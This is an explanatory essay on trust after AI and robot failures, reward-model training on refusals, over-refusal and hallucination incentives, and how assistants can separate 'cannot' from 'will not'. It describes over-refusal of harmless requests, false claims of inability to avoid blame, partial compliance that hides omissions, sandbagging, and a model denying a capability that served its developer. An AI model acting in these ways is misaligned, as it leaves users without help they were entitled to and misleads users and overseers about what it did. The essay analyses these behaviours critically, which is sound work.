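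When people learned that a weak sensor was the cause, their ratings of the robot's benevolence and integrity recovered almost completely. When they learned that the robot had made a deliberate choice, its integrity rating stayed at its post-explosion level and its benevolence rating fell further. Kox and colleagues found the same pattern for the human partner, but with only 22 people per type of partner, they could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two.

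More surprisingly, the ability rating of the robot that chose a risky route recovered no further than that of the robot with the bad sensor. Kox and colleagues had expected participants to regain confidence in its skill once they learned of the choice, because the robot had no defect. Perhaps participants thought that a guide that leads people towards explosives has done its job badly, whatever the reason. The explanation also didn't make clear whether the robot had detected the explosive before recommending the route.

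Some of the gap may come from the admission rather than the cause, since only the robot with the weak sensor admitted to failing, while the other justified itself. But a similar asymmetry appears in another experiment, described in an abstract in CPS-VO, an online research archive. After a robot broke people's trust and then behaved in a trustworthy way, ratings of its performance recovered, but ratings of its process and purpose, roughly the machine equivalents of integrity and benevolence, did not.

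### Whether a technical fault looks dishonest

Zhang asked whether people separate competence from integrity as clearly for a robot as for a person. In an online experiment, 291 students watched videos of a NAO robot answering questions about a medical prescription. The robot gave a partly correct answer, gave an irrelevant one or failed to respond. It then apologised and blamed itself, apologised and blamed something else, denied the error or did nothing to repair it. Each student was assigned three versions, which produced 743 usable observations.

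All three failures were technical, so an apology should have worked better than a denial, and it mostly did. Denial was worse than doing nothing, mainly because it made the robot seem less honest. Trust in the robot's integrity averaged 4.25 out of 7 after a denial and 4.64 when the robot attempted no repair, while trust in its competence did not differ significantly between the two.

The partly correct answers lowered trust in the robot's integrity more than silence did (4.35 against 4.71). Zhang suggests that such errors are harder to catch and may therefore look like deliberate deception. That would help explain why people call a chatbot's plausible false answer a lie, although Zhang's participants rated trust, not whether the robot had lied.

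Zhang concludes that people may distinguish competence from integrity differently when the agent is a machine, but the evidence is indirect. Ratings of the robot's competence and integrity were correlated (0.64), and a purely technical fault affected both. The same thing can happen with people. In a pilot study for Kim's experiment, either accusation lowered ratings of both the applicant's competence and her integrity. Zhang also never showed the robot acting dishonestly, so integrity failures couldn't be compared with technical ones.

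The students also rated the cause of each failure on Weiner's dimensions. They trusted the robot more when they thought the cause was temporary, though this explained only about 8% of the variation in trust. Neither kind of apology made the cause seem more temporary or less controllable than doing nothing did, and denial did not make it seem more external. So the robot's words could change how much people trusted it without detectably changing what they thought had caused the failure. If that holds up, the theory behind Zhang's study was wrong to assume that trust repair works mainly by correcting people's attributions.

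### A robot that takes the blame

Robots can also influence trust by saying whose fault a failure was. In *I think you are doing a bad job!*, van der Hoorn, Neerincx and de Graaf (2021) had 60 people team up with the robot Pepper to count objects in pictures. The scoreboard always placed the team sixth and showed that either Pepper or the participant had done worse. Pepper then said either "I think I am doing a bad job" or "I think you are doing a bad job". In half of the groups, Pepper blamed the wrong one.

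When Pepper blamed itself, people rated it as friendlier and its character as more trustworthy, and they were more willing to work with it again. Their trust in its reliability did not change significantly. Whether the blame was accurate had no significant effect on any measure of trust, even though the scoreboard showed when Pepper was wrong. With 15 people per group, the experiment was too small to rule out a modest loss of trust from false blame.

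In a second game, the researchers tested whether people acted on their trust. Pepper contradicted the participant about whether a picture contained more black or more white, and the participant chose the final answer. Participants accepted Pepper's answer more often if it had blamed itself, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.068). Some said afterwards that they had tried to balance Pepper's answers and their own, which is closer to politeness than to trust. Others believed Pepper had a sensor for measuring colours.

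Self-blame therefore clearly improved what people said about Pepper, but it is unclear whether it changed how much they relied on it. Almost everyone Pepper blamed was indignant, so the results could also reflect dislike of being criticised more than approval of a robot that takes responsibility.

### How trust recovers, and when it stops recovering

In *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration*, Guo (2026) tracked how trust changed when a teammate made a mistake and then tried to repair it. Forty people built block figures over three rounds, following spoken instructions from a human or from Navel, a humanlike robot. In the second round, the instructions contained a deliberate error, which the teammate then acknowledged. Before the third round, the teammate apologised, explained the error and promised to be more careful, a promise the teammate kept.

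| Average rating | After round 1 | After the mistake | After the repair and round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence, human | 6.32 | 4.31 | 5.96 |
| Competence, robot | 6.19 | 4.39 | 5.81 |
| Benevolence, human | 5.39 | 5.22 | 5.58 |
| Benevolence, robot | 3.36 | 4.54 | 4.99 |
| Willingness to rely, human | 6.10 | 4.35 | 5.70 |
| Willingness to rely, robot | 4.71 | 4.34 | 4.92 |

Guo expected the robot to lose more trust than the human after the mistake, but overall it lost less. Competence ratings hardly differed, with both teammates losing about two points and regaining most of them. The robot lost less trust overall because people thought it was more caring after its mistake than before. By the second questionnaire, it had already said the error was its own. One participant liked that it "wanted to shoulder the blame" but doubted whether it had understood what went wrong.

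Since every participant received the repair, the experiment can't separate the effect of the apology from that of a faultless third round. Perceived benevolence may also have risen simply because people got used to the robot.

People said they were less willing to rely on the robot than on the human, both at the start and at the end, even though they rated the two as about equally competent. This measures only stated willingness. Participants had to follow the instructions, so Guo could not observe whether they would have handed the next task to someone else.

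Navel failed once and then did well, but Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert study robots that keep failing. In 2021, they expected each method of repairing trust to affect ratings of a robot's ability, benevolence and integrity differently. In a later study, described by the World Economic Forum (2023), they found that trust could not be fully restored after three failures, even though an attempt at repair followed each one.

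This result fits both halves of Kim's explanation. One failure may be bad luck, but three suggest a lasting lack of skill. A robot that says each time that the problem won't recur has also broken a promise, so a competence failure may gradually become an integrity failure.

Esterwood adds that a robot that has improved may never get the chance to show it, and Robert warns that workers may bypass the robot. This problem tends not to show up in experiments. In one, people who bet on a robot arm regained most of their confidence after watching it succeed twice, but the researchers had arranged for them to keep watching. Someone at home who has stopped using an assistant doesn't see its later successes.

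### "Could not" and "would not" as reasons for a refusal

None of these experiments had a machine refuse the same request for different reasons. Kox and colleagues compared inability with choice as explanations for the same harm, but their robot had led someone towards an explosion. Putting speed before a teammate's safety almost inevitably looks uncaring, while refusing on principle need not, so their result may not apply to refusals. Nahar and colleagues' chatbot did refuse requests, but it never gave a principle as its reason, so their study tested only one side of the comparison.

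Research on people suggests that silence about the reason is a poor choice. Zhang describes a 2007 study by Ferrin and colleagues in which people who would neither confirm nor deny an accusation regained less trust than those who gave whichever of those answers worked better. This was true whether the accusation was about competence or integrity. The finding may not apply to refusals given without a reason, since the user hasn't accused the chatbot of anything.

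Claiming inability is probably the excuse that loses the least trust in the short run. Kox's robot regained more goodwill by citing a weak sensor than by defending a choice, and Pepper's false self-blame did it no measurable harm. But if people react to learning that an "I can't" was untrue as they reacted to the guilty applicant's denial, the excuse will reduce trust more than an honest "I'm not allowed to" would have.

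## How ratings of refusals shape the training of language models

Users' dislike of refusals can change how later models refuse, because developers train language models on people's judgments of their responses. Raters compare two responses to the same request and choose the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, on these choices (the preference data) so that it gives higher scores to the responses raters chose. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. If raters tend to choose answers over refusals, the next version will refuse less, perhaps even when refusing would be right.

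### From choices to scores

The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. If responses A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A beats B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)).

Only the gap between the scores matters, and rearranging the formula gives

r_A − r_B = ln(P(A beats B) / P(B beats A)).

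For example, if answers win 75% of comparisons against refusals, an answer scores ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.1, more than a refusal.

How much this gap changes the language model depends on the last step of training, when developers usually limit how far the model moves from its earlier behaviour. A number β sets how strict the limit is. In theory, the best compromise between following the ratings and keeping the earlier behaviour multiplies the odds of refusing by e^(−gap/β). A model that used to refuse half the time would then refuse 25% of the time if β = 1, 10% if β = 0.5 and about 1% if β = 0.25. Real training only approximates this result, but if β is small, raters who prefer the refusal one time in four could still produce a model that almost never refuses.

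### What a choice leaves out

A rater who chooses an answer over a refusal doesn't record what kind of refusal they rejected. It might have been an honest "I don't know", a justified safety refusal, or an over-refusal. The next table divides 100 invented comparisons among these three kinds.

| Kind of refusal | Comparisons | Won by the refusal | Answer's lead in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest "I don't know" | 40 | 12 | 0.8 |
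| Needed safety refusal | 20 | 9 | 0.2 |
| Over-refusal | 40 | 4 | 2.2 |
| All refusals | 100 | 25 | 1.1 |

A reward model that gave every refusal the same score would apply the gap of 1.1 to all three kinds. It would penalize necessary safety refusals far more than the raters did, and over-refusals only half as much as they did.

Actual reward models do better than this because they read both the request and the response. They can learn that raters mind a refusal less when it answers a request for bomb instructions than when it answers a request for a bread recipe. But they can learn only from the text. If a chatbot replies "I don't know" to a question about an obscure court case, the reply is honest only if the chatbot lacks the information, which neither the rater nor the reward model can determine.

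Developers could ask raters to record the reason for each refusal, but von Recum and colleagues' annotators often disagreed when they tried something similar. An older remedy is to collect separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, as Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic did in 2022. With two scores, a needed safety refusal can make up for a low helpfulness score with a high harmlessness score. The two scores don't distinguish an honest "I don't know" from an over-refusal, because both look equally unhelpful and harmless.

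### How refusals fare in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where people type a request, see responses from two models, and vote for one or declare a tie. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, each limited to a single request. Pasch labelled 3,500 responses by hand and used them to train a program that sorted the rest with 88% accuracy. The program separated technical refusals, where the model lacks the ability or information, from ethical refusals, made for legal, moral or safety reasons.

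Ordinary answers won 36% of their comparisons, technical refusals won 16% and ethical refusals won 8%. Technical refusals won 13% of their comparisons against ordinary answers, and ethical refusals won 4%. The difference between the two kinds of refusal remained after Pasch adjusted for the model, response length and how closely the response matched the request.

The data don't quite show that people resent "will not" more than "cannot". The labels describe the reason an informed reader would infer for a refusal, which may not be the reason the chatbot gave. Pasch's example of an ethical refusal is "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that request", in reply to a question about hacking a computer. The two kinds of refusal were also responses to different requests. Someone who asks for the current gold price may prefer "I do not have access to real time data" because the other model plainly made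 up a number, whereas someone who asks for a dark joke may get a good one from the other model. Pasch acknowledges that votes don't show why people chose as they did.

Voters in Chatbot Arena judge responses to their own requests, so they aren't neutral about whether a request deserved a refusal. OpenAI's moderation software flagged only 30% of the requests that led to ethical refusals. The rest included light-hearted jokes and cheating in video games, which suggests a good deal of over-refusal. But even when the software had flagged the request, ethical refusals won only 11% of the time (15% for requests flagged as illicit), compared with 7% when it had not. Hired raters with written instructions might well have voted for more of these refusals.

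Ethical refusals one standard deviation longer than average won about 9 percentage points more often, while longer technical refusals did not do significantly better.

If developers trained a model on such votes, it could score better by presenting a refusal as a technical limit, whether or not the limit was real. To test this, researchers would need to show raters the same refused request with different reasons for the refusal.

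### When language models do the judging

Collecting human choices is slow and expensive, so developers increasingly have language models compare the responses instead. In a follow-up study, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025), Pasch gave the same comparisons to GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 70B. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the Bradley-Terry formula to the wins and losses, without the ties, so it is only a rough guide to what a reward model would learn.

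| Judge | Kind of refusal | Won | Lost | Tied | Opponent's lead in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Ethical | 8% | 51% | 41% | 1.9 |
| Users | Technical | 16% | 46% | 39% | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o | Ethical | 31% | 50% | 19% | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o | Technical | 27% | 59% | 14% | 0.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | Ethical | 27% | 58% | 15% | 0.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | Technical | 24% | 66% | 9% | 1.0 |

Users penalised ethical refusals more than technical ones, while both language models penalised technical refusals more. Pasch calls the models' preference for ethical refusals a moderation bias and suggests that it comes from training that rewarded caution.

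The rise in the win rate from 8% to 31% exaggerates the difference between users and GPT-4o, because GPT-4o declared far fewer ties. Ordinary answers also won more often when GPT-4o judged them (46%) than when users did (36%). Pasch's regression gives a fairer comparison, since it adjusts for whether the other model also refused. In it, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 32 percentage points with users, 23 with Llama and 12 with GPT-4o.

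Training on human votes would therefore push a model towards saying "I don't have access to that", while training on the votes of these two language models would push it towards "that would be wrong". Neither kind of vote rewards a reason for being true. Training with language models as judges might help explain why most of the refusals that Li and colleagues studied gave ethical reasons, though refusals of harmful requests would tend to give such reasons anyway. Pasch did not observe any model's training, and both language models used as judges in the study are now old.

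### What reward models prefer

Zheng and colleagues tested five openly available reward models that developers had widely used in training, along with GPT-4o, which rated responses from −3 to 3. All six evaluators scored the five kinds of response from the user study, from a full answer to a flat refusal. Some requests looked harmless and others looked harmful, and each appeared once on its own, once with a benign motive and once with a malicious one.

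Users had liked partial compliance best among the ways of refusing, but the evaluators often ranked it last. Several evaluators ranked the flat refusal first when the motive was malicious, although users had rated it worst. Adding a malicious motive to the harmless-looking requests made most evaluators switch from preferring answers to preferring flat or explained refusals.

The reward models also differed in how they ranked responses to requests that looked harmful. Two ranked the full answer first whatever the motive, while others ranked it lower. Two developers who started with the same language model could therefore end up with quite different refusals by choosing different reward models.

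Zheng and colleagues describe the gap between evaluators and users as a misalignment that training should correct. That is doubtful for malicious requests, since a person who imagines wanting to burn evidence is a poor judge of whether a chatbot should help. It is also doubtful for partial compliance, because users may have liked those answers for concealing that anything was missing. A reward model that scores such answers low might be matching an honest rater's judgment, or it might just be scoring vague text low, and rankings can't show which. People with bad intentions don't usually announce them, so in everyday use a reward model's input would rarely include a malicious motive.

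### Training against over-refusal

Some researchers add a separate penalty for refusing harmless requests. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), the reward on harmless requests is the average of two scores, one from a reward model that favours helpful answers and one from GPT-5 mini, which grades how severe a refusal is.

| Grade | What GPT-5 mini looks for |
|---|---|
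| 1 | A direct answer |
| 2 | A hedged answer that may omit key details, or a refusal that offers a useful alternative |
| 3 | A clear "can't" or "won't" with little explanation |
| 4 | A refusal that cites policy or says the request is not allowed |
| 5 | A shutdown that moralises or also refuses safe requests nearby |

Penalising refusals of harmless requests makes sense, since most of them are mistakes. But this scale gives "can't" and "won't" the same grade, and it gives a refusal that names a rule a worse grade than one that gives no reason. A user who wants to know whether a rule or a missing skill stood in the way would prefer the refusal that names the rule. The scale also gives an answer that leaves out key details a milder grade than an open refusal, so it may encourage hidden refusals.

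The penalty could cause another problem if the harmless requests include some that the model can't fulfil. A model with no web access that truthfully replies "I can't open that link" would receive a 3, and one that invents the page's contents would receive a 1. The other half of the reward might penalize the invention, but only if the text contained signs that the contents were made up.

### Users who leave and users who ask again

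Developers can also learn from what people do after a refusal. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured whether users sent another message after the chatbot's first response. The same model can, by chance, refuse one request and answer a nearly identical one. Kireyev compared such cases in logs of real conversations with 15 models, using only requests that moderation software had scored as at least slightly risky.

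Four of the models appeared in two sets of logs, making 19 combinations of model and data, 13 of which had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of the 13, a refusal reduced the share of users who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points, with the largest drop for the original GPT-4 from March 2023. The other six showed no clear effect. Matching similar requests can't rule out every hidden difference between them, but it gives better evidence of cause and effect than simply comparing refused and answered requests.

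Whether a user stays or leaves after a refusal is an ambiguous sign of satisfaction. The only clearly positive estimate, a rise of 8 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo in one set of logs, was not statistically significant. Kireyev traces it to persistent users who retried the refused request because they were dissatisfied, perhaps believing that the chatbot could have helped. Someone who leaves after reading "I don't know" may have believed the chatbot and sensibly looked elsewhere. Kireyev also counts refusals for safety, policy and lack of capability as one kind. A developer who trained a model to keep people chatting would therefore discourage honest abstention along with over-refusal.

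### Tests that give no credit for "I don't know"

Developers also train their models to do well on standard tests, and these can discourage abstention too. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is one reason models still state falsehoods with confidence. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with any chance of guessing correctly therefore scores higher on average by guessing than by abstaining.

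Researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. A random guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so on most tests guessing still scores better on average than admitting ignorance.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. The first abstains on the remaining 40, and the second guesses and gets four right. With one point for each right answer and no penalty for wrong ones, the first scores 60 and the second 64, although the second has given 36 false answers. If each wrong answer lost a point, the second would score only 28. In general, if a wrong answer loses c points, guessing raises the expected score only when the probability of being right is greater than c/(1 + c). That threshold is 50% when a wrong answer loses one point and 75% when it loses three.

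Kalai and colleagues therefore want the designers of widely used tests to change how they score them. They think that adding a few special tests for hallucination would achieve little, because models would still lose points for abstaining on all the others. They base their explanation on an argument about incentives, not an experiment. They also note that training after the first stage, including training on human preferences, has reduced some kinds of falsehood, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. But raters may also encourage guessing. If they choose between responses the way Nahar and colleagues' participants rated them, they will prefer a plausible false answer to an honest refusal.

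OpenAI, where several of the researchers work, has changed some of its practices. Its SimpleQA test of factual questions, introduced before their paper, counts "not attempted" separately from wrong answers, as OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* explains. Under its published rules for models, expressing uncertainty is also better than giving confident information that may be wrong. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of its smaller models on SimpleQA, and the last row of the table adds what they would score if a point were deducted for each wrong answer.

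| Result on SimpleQA | o4-mini (older) | gpt-5-thinking-mini (newer) |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
| Correct | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Correct minus wrong | −51 | −4 |

The older model ranks slightly higher on correct answers alone. The newer one gave about a third as many wrong answers and was right on almost half of the questions it attempted, compared with a quarter for the older one. These figures suggest a developer can teach a model to abstain much more often without losing many correct answers.

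The comparison covers two models from one company and doesn't reveal which change in training made the difference. The newer model came out shortly before Kalai and colleagues published their paper, so its behaviour can't be a response to the paper. The problem also remains unsolved elsewhere. Nahar and colleagues cite AbstentionBench, a test built on unanswerable questions, on which even leading models had trouble abstaining when they should.

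## How an AI system could signal "cannot" and "will not" separately

A model that abstains when it doesn't know something still has to make clear that it is abstaining. A message distinguishes between two causes only if the model is much more likely to give it for one than for the other. If the model uses the same sentence for a missing fact, a company rule and a moral objection, users can't tell which one applies.

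### When "I can't" is informative

Suppose a user thinks a refusal is equally likely to come from inability or from some other cause, such as a rule or the system's own leanings. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the system is unable after it says "I can't" is the rate at which it says this when unable, divided by the sum of that rate and the rate at which it says this in other refusals. The rates below are invented.

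| Says "I can't" when unable | Says "I can't" in other refusals | Probability of inability after "I can't" |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 53% |
| 90% | 40% | 69% |
| 90% | 5% | 95% |
| 50% | 5% | 91% |

The top row is close to ordinary English, in which "I can't" also covers rules and moral objections, and users learn almost nothing from the phrase. Saying "I can't" in every case of inability would raise the figure only to 56%. Avoiding the phrase in other refusals helps far more. In the bottom row, the system says "I can't" in only half of the cases where it is unable, yet users can rely on the phrase because the system rarely uses it otherwise.

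Other wordings then become informative too. If a system declines without saying "I can't", the probability of inability falls to about 10% for the system in the third row, but only to 33% for the one in the top row.

The user's starting estimate also matters. A user who requests something most chatbots refuse on principle might put the chance of inability at 5%. Hearing "I can't" from the system in the third row would raise that to only 49%. To raise it to 95%, the system would have to use "I can't" in no more than about one in 400 of its other refusals.

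### The advantage of claiming inability

These rates will stay the same only if nobody gains by changing them. People seem to forgive a machine a little more readily when it is unable to do something than when it is unwilling. Spectators blamed a robot less for dropping a toy than for throwing it away, and Chatbot Arena users voted for technical refusals more often than ethical ones. If so, a developer can reduce blame by having its system say "I can't" when the truth is "I won't".

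In a hypothetical example, a user gives a system 2 points of blame if sure it was unable and 10 if sure it was unwilling. A user who is unsure gives a weighted average of the two.

| Says "I can't" when unable | Says "I can't" in other refusals | Blame after "I can't" | Blame after "I won't" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 2.4 | 10 |
| 90% | 80% | 5.8 | 10 |
| 100% | 100% | 6.0 | 10 |

As more systems use "I can't" as an excuse, users stop believing it, and the blame that follows it rises from 2.4 to 6.0. That is still less than the 10 for admitting unwillingness, so no developer gains by being the first to do so. Systems that really are unable lose out, because users now give them three times the blame they deserve. This could happen without anyone planning it, since training on users' votes would push a model the same way.

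The risk of discovery is one restraint on false claims of inability. Suppose a user who catches a false "I can't" gives 30 points, 10 for the refusal and 20 for the untruth. Using the figures in the top row, the false excuse is an advantage only if users catch fewer than about 28% of such claims. At present they probably catch far fewer, since they can seldom test what a system can do.

Claiming inability also has a drawback. Li and colleagues draw on politeness research, which holds that the wording of a refusal determines whose self-image suffers, and that speakers who claim inability damage their own. A company that sells a programming assistant may well prefer customers to think the assistant has strict rules than to think it can't program.

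The models Li and colleagues tested on harmful requests hardly ever claimed inability, so there may be little incentive to present a refusal as an inability when most people would approve of the refusal. The incentive is probably stronger when a refusal serves the developer, as when a model said it had no function for evaluating its own provider.

### Wording that fits the cause

The cheapest improvement is to use different words for different causes. Each wording in the table also points to a different next step.

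| Cause | Wording that fits | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Missing tool | "I have no web access here." | Paste in the text |
| Missing knowledge | "I don't know, and I found no source." | Look elsewhere |
| Operator's rule | "This service only lets me discuss banking." | Ask a general chatbot |
| Developer's rule | "My developer forbids this in every product." | Complain to the developer, or stop asking |
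| Leaning from training | "I could write this, but I won't." | Give more context, or go elsewhere |
| Possible misunderstanding | "I'm reading this as a request to open someone else's account." | Correct the reading |

Naming the missing tool or the rule helps more than choosing correctly between "cannot" and "will not", because the user can often check it. Someone who reads "I have no web access here" can look at the product's settings. Users would therefore be more likely to catch a developer who used that sentence as a false excuse than one who used "I can't help with that".

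When an AI system refuses because of a rule, it also helps the user to know whose rule it is. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list the order since September 2025 as root, system, developer, user and guideline. Nobody can override a root rule in a conversation. Users can explicitly override user-level rules, and context can outweigh guidelines, which are weak defaults, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. A refusal that named the rule's level would show the user whether asking again could help.

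A user can sometimes find the source of a rule by trying another product. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) encouraged, but did not require, outside developers to follow some of its principles, and promised that users could always get "a transparent experience" in OpenAI's own products. If an airline's chatbot declines a question that ChatGPT answers, the most likely causes are the airline's instructions or a missing tool. This comparison works only if the user knows which company's model the airline uses.

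Pointing users to another source helps them whatever the reason for the failure or refusal. It is also some evidence against a moral objection, since a system that refused on moral grounds would be unlikely to direct people to a source that would fulfil the request. But it doesn't show whether the system is unable to help or not allowed to. Gemini's replies to election questions suggested Google Search, for example, even though Gemini had been deliberately restricted from answering.

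### A record that others can check

The model writes all of this wording, so the stated reason may not be the real one. The robot software by Briggs and Scheutz avoided part of this problem because the check that failed determined which sentence the robot said. A language model has no such list of checks, but the software around it can record some of the facts, such as whether web search was switched on, whether a filter blocked the request and what instructions the operator had given. A product could display the relevant record beside the reply, in text that the model doesn't write.

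Such a record would be good evidence that a tool was missing. It would be weaker evidence that an operator's rule caused the refusal, since an instruction can be present without causing it. It would not show tendencies learned in training. To find those, a tester would have to remove the operator's instructions, supply the tools and repeat the request many times. If the model kept refusing a task that it performed in other settings, the best remaining explanation would be unwillingness or a rule learned in training.

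Published rules make some explanations for refusals easier to check. An outsider can compare "a rule forbids this" with the published rules, but has little to check "I judged this unwise" against. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, accepts that clear rules are more transparent in advance and make violations easier to identify. Anthropic still generally prefers to cultivate judgment, because rules can't anticipate every situation.

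Developers and researchers also test whether models follow the published documents. Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe OpenAI's own tests in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, and *SpecEval* is an outside comparison of several companies' models with their developers' documents. Outside tests are more convincing because a company has an interest in passing its own. Any such test has to check both what a model says it will do and what its reply contains. Li and colleagues note that the two often differ, as when a model announces a refusal and then provides the answer.

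### What openness costs

An accurate reason can help people get around a refusal. If a chatbot explains that it left out a dose because the user hadn't mentioned being a nurse, the user will probably mention it in the next message. Even a plain "I won't" implies that the system could. Someone looking for a dangerous recipe would learn that it may be worth trying again, whereas "I can't" might have led them to give up.

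A developer can avoid revealing whether a system is able to do something, without making a false statement, by having it use one neutral sentence for a whole subject, such as "I don't help with this, whether or not I could". The system would have to use the sentence even for questions it couldn't answer, or users would soon work out that it meant "I could". This would also keep honest users from learning whether the system can't or won't help. Refusing to confirm or deny reduces trust between people, so a developer should probably keep this approach for the most dangerous subjects.

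Operators may also want to keep their instructions private, and the Model Spec has rules on the confidentiality of developers' messages. But a chatbot can admit that an instruction exists without revealing it. "The company that runs this service has limited what I can discuss" is enough for the user to know whom to ask.

Explaining a refusal can turn into lecturing. Li and colleagues warn that models which often describe sensitive requests as wrong may leave users feeling shamed or provoked, which undermines the purpose of refusing safely. They also cite research on "blind refusal", in which models decline to help people evade a rule even when the rule is unjust or absurd. A model that won't help a tenant get around a ridiculous building regulation doesn't also need to judge the tenant. It can say "I won't write this", which makes clear that it is choosing to refuse.

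An AI system can explain why it cannot do something without making its reply much longer. "I have no web access here" is one word longer than "I can't help with that". Still, developers are trying to shorten replies. OpenAI updated one model in March 2026 to cut unnecessary caveats and another in May to produce fewer overly long responses. Most users will welcome this, but a statement that something is missing resembles a caveat, so training that penalises caveats could remove it.

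### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values on 29 October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One of them, honesty and transparency, means being truthful about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Two months earlier, OpenAI had added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Saying "I can't" when the model is able to help but won't would conflict with both the value and the section.

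Anthropic addresses declining more directly in a passage that appears in Mowshowitz's post *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*. Claude may withhold its reasons for declining if it judges this prudent, but it must make clear that it isn't helping, as a "transparent conscientious objector". If Claude helps with only part of a task, it must either do its best or make clear where it is falling short. It must not sandbag, which means deliberately giving a worse answer while implying that it is the best it can do. People who test AI systems also need to know that a system isn't sandbagging, because a poor result shows that it lacks an ability only if it was trying to do well.

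Anthropic's passage therefore requires Claude to be open about declining, but not about why. Claude could satisfy it by saying "I'm not going to help with that part", which wouldn't tell the user whether a rule or Claude's own judgment was responsible. OpenAI's value covers what the model knows and does, which comes closer to the cause, but it doesn't obviously oblige a model to say which rule stopped it.

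Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's Model Spec as made up of rules of action and Anthropic's constitution as concerned with character and virtue. If that is right, "I'm not allowed to" would more often be accurate for OpenAI's models and "I won't" for Claude. The difference is one of degree, since OpenAI also wants its models to use judgment and Anthropic also sets some absolute limits. Anthropic hopes that Claude will understand and agree with the reasons for its rules, and a model that agreed with a rule could truthfully give either answer.

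"Could not" and "would not" can mix in one task, as an example from OpenAI's new Model Spec shows. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a French news article, describes a user who tells ChatGPT to use any means to get a $150 flight-change fee cancelled. The airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers, and ChatGPT must not invent a death in the family. It has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user agrees to pay. "I couldn't get the fee cancelled" would be true, but ChatGPT could have tried lying and chose not to. A fuller report would mention the exception and say that ChatGPT hadn't claimed it because it didn't apply. The user would then know that the failure wasn't due to poor negotiating.

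Both companies present these documents as aims. OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Model Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to the constitution, and promises to report departures in places such as its system cards, the documents it publishes about its models. Neither document therefore guarantees that an assistant's "I can't" is accurate.

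### Safe completions and partial compliance

OpenAI changed how its models refuse when it released GPT-5. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* (August 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The user could be preparing for the Fourth of July, doing research for school or building explosives. Refusal training teaches a model to choose between a full answer and none, which is difficult when the request is the same in all three cases. Safe-completion training instead focuses on the answer, rewarding the model for being as helpful as it can within safety limits.

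OpenAI reports, in an assessment of its own method, that this improved both safety and helpfulness compared with refusal training, especially for requests that could serve good or bad ends. The assessment doesn't settle whether users can recognise what the model has withheld, since an answer can be safe and useful without revealing that something was left out.

In September 2025, OpenAI made safe completion the refusal style in the Model Spec and predicted "more helpful and transparent model responses around safety boundaries". This style probably replaced the older rule that a refusal should briefly state that the model can't help. It can be more transparent, but only if the model says that it has left something out. In response to the firework question, the model might explain how professionals ignite displays safely and add that it is leaving out the energy figure because it could help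 someone build a bomb.

Zheng and colleagues define partial compliance as a general answer without any such admission, and say it creates "an illusion of compliance". It fails Anthropic's standard, which forbids implying that a deliberately weaker answer is the best the model can do. It is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's, because a model that hides an omission isn't being truthful about what it is doing. Clubic reports that OpenAI, writing about personalised answers, says users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation. Users of a chatbot that leaves things out without telling them would have the same worry about every vague reply.

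A chatbot could still give general information and add a sentence such as "I've kept this general on purpose", but it is uncertain whether people would still like the answer. Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance because it cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal, but none of their replies combined a general answer with an admission that something was missing. The closest was redirection, which declines openly and offers related information, and it satisfied people much less than partial compliance did. Some of that gap must come from the redirections being less useful, since they moved to a safer topic. The rest may be because the chatbot didn't admit that it was refusing when it partially complied.
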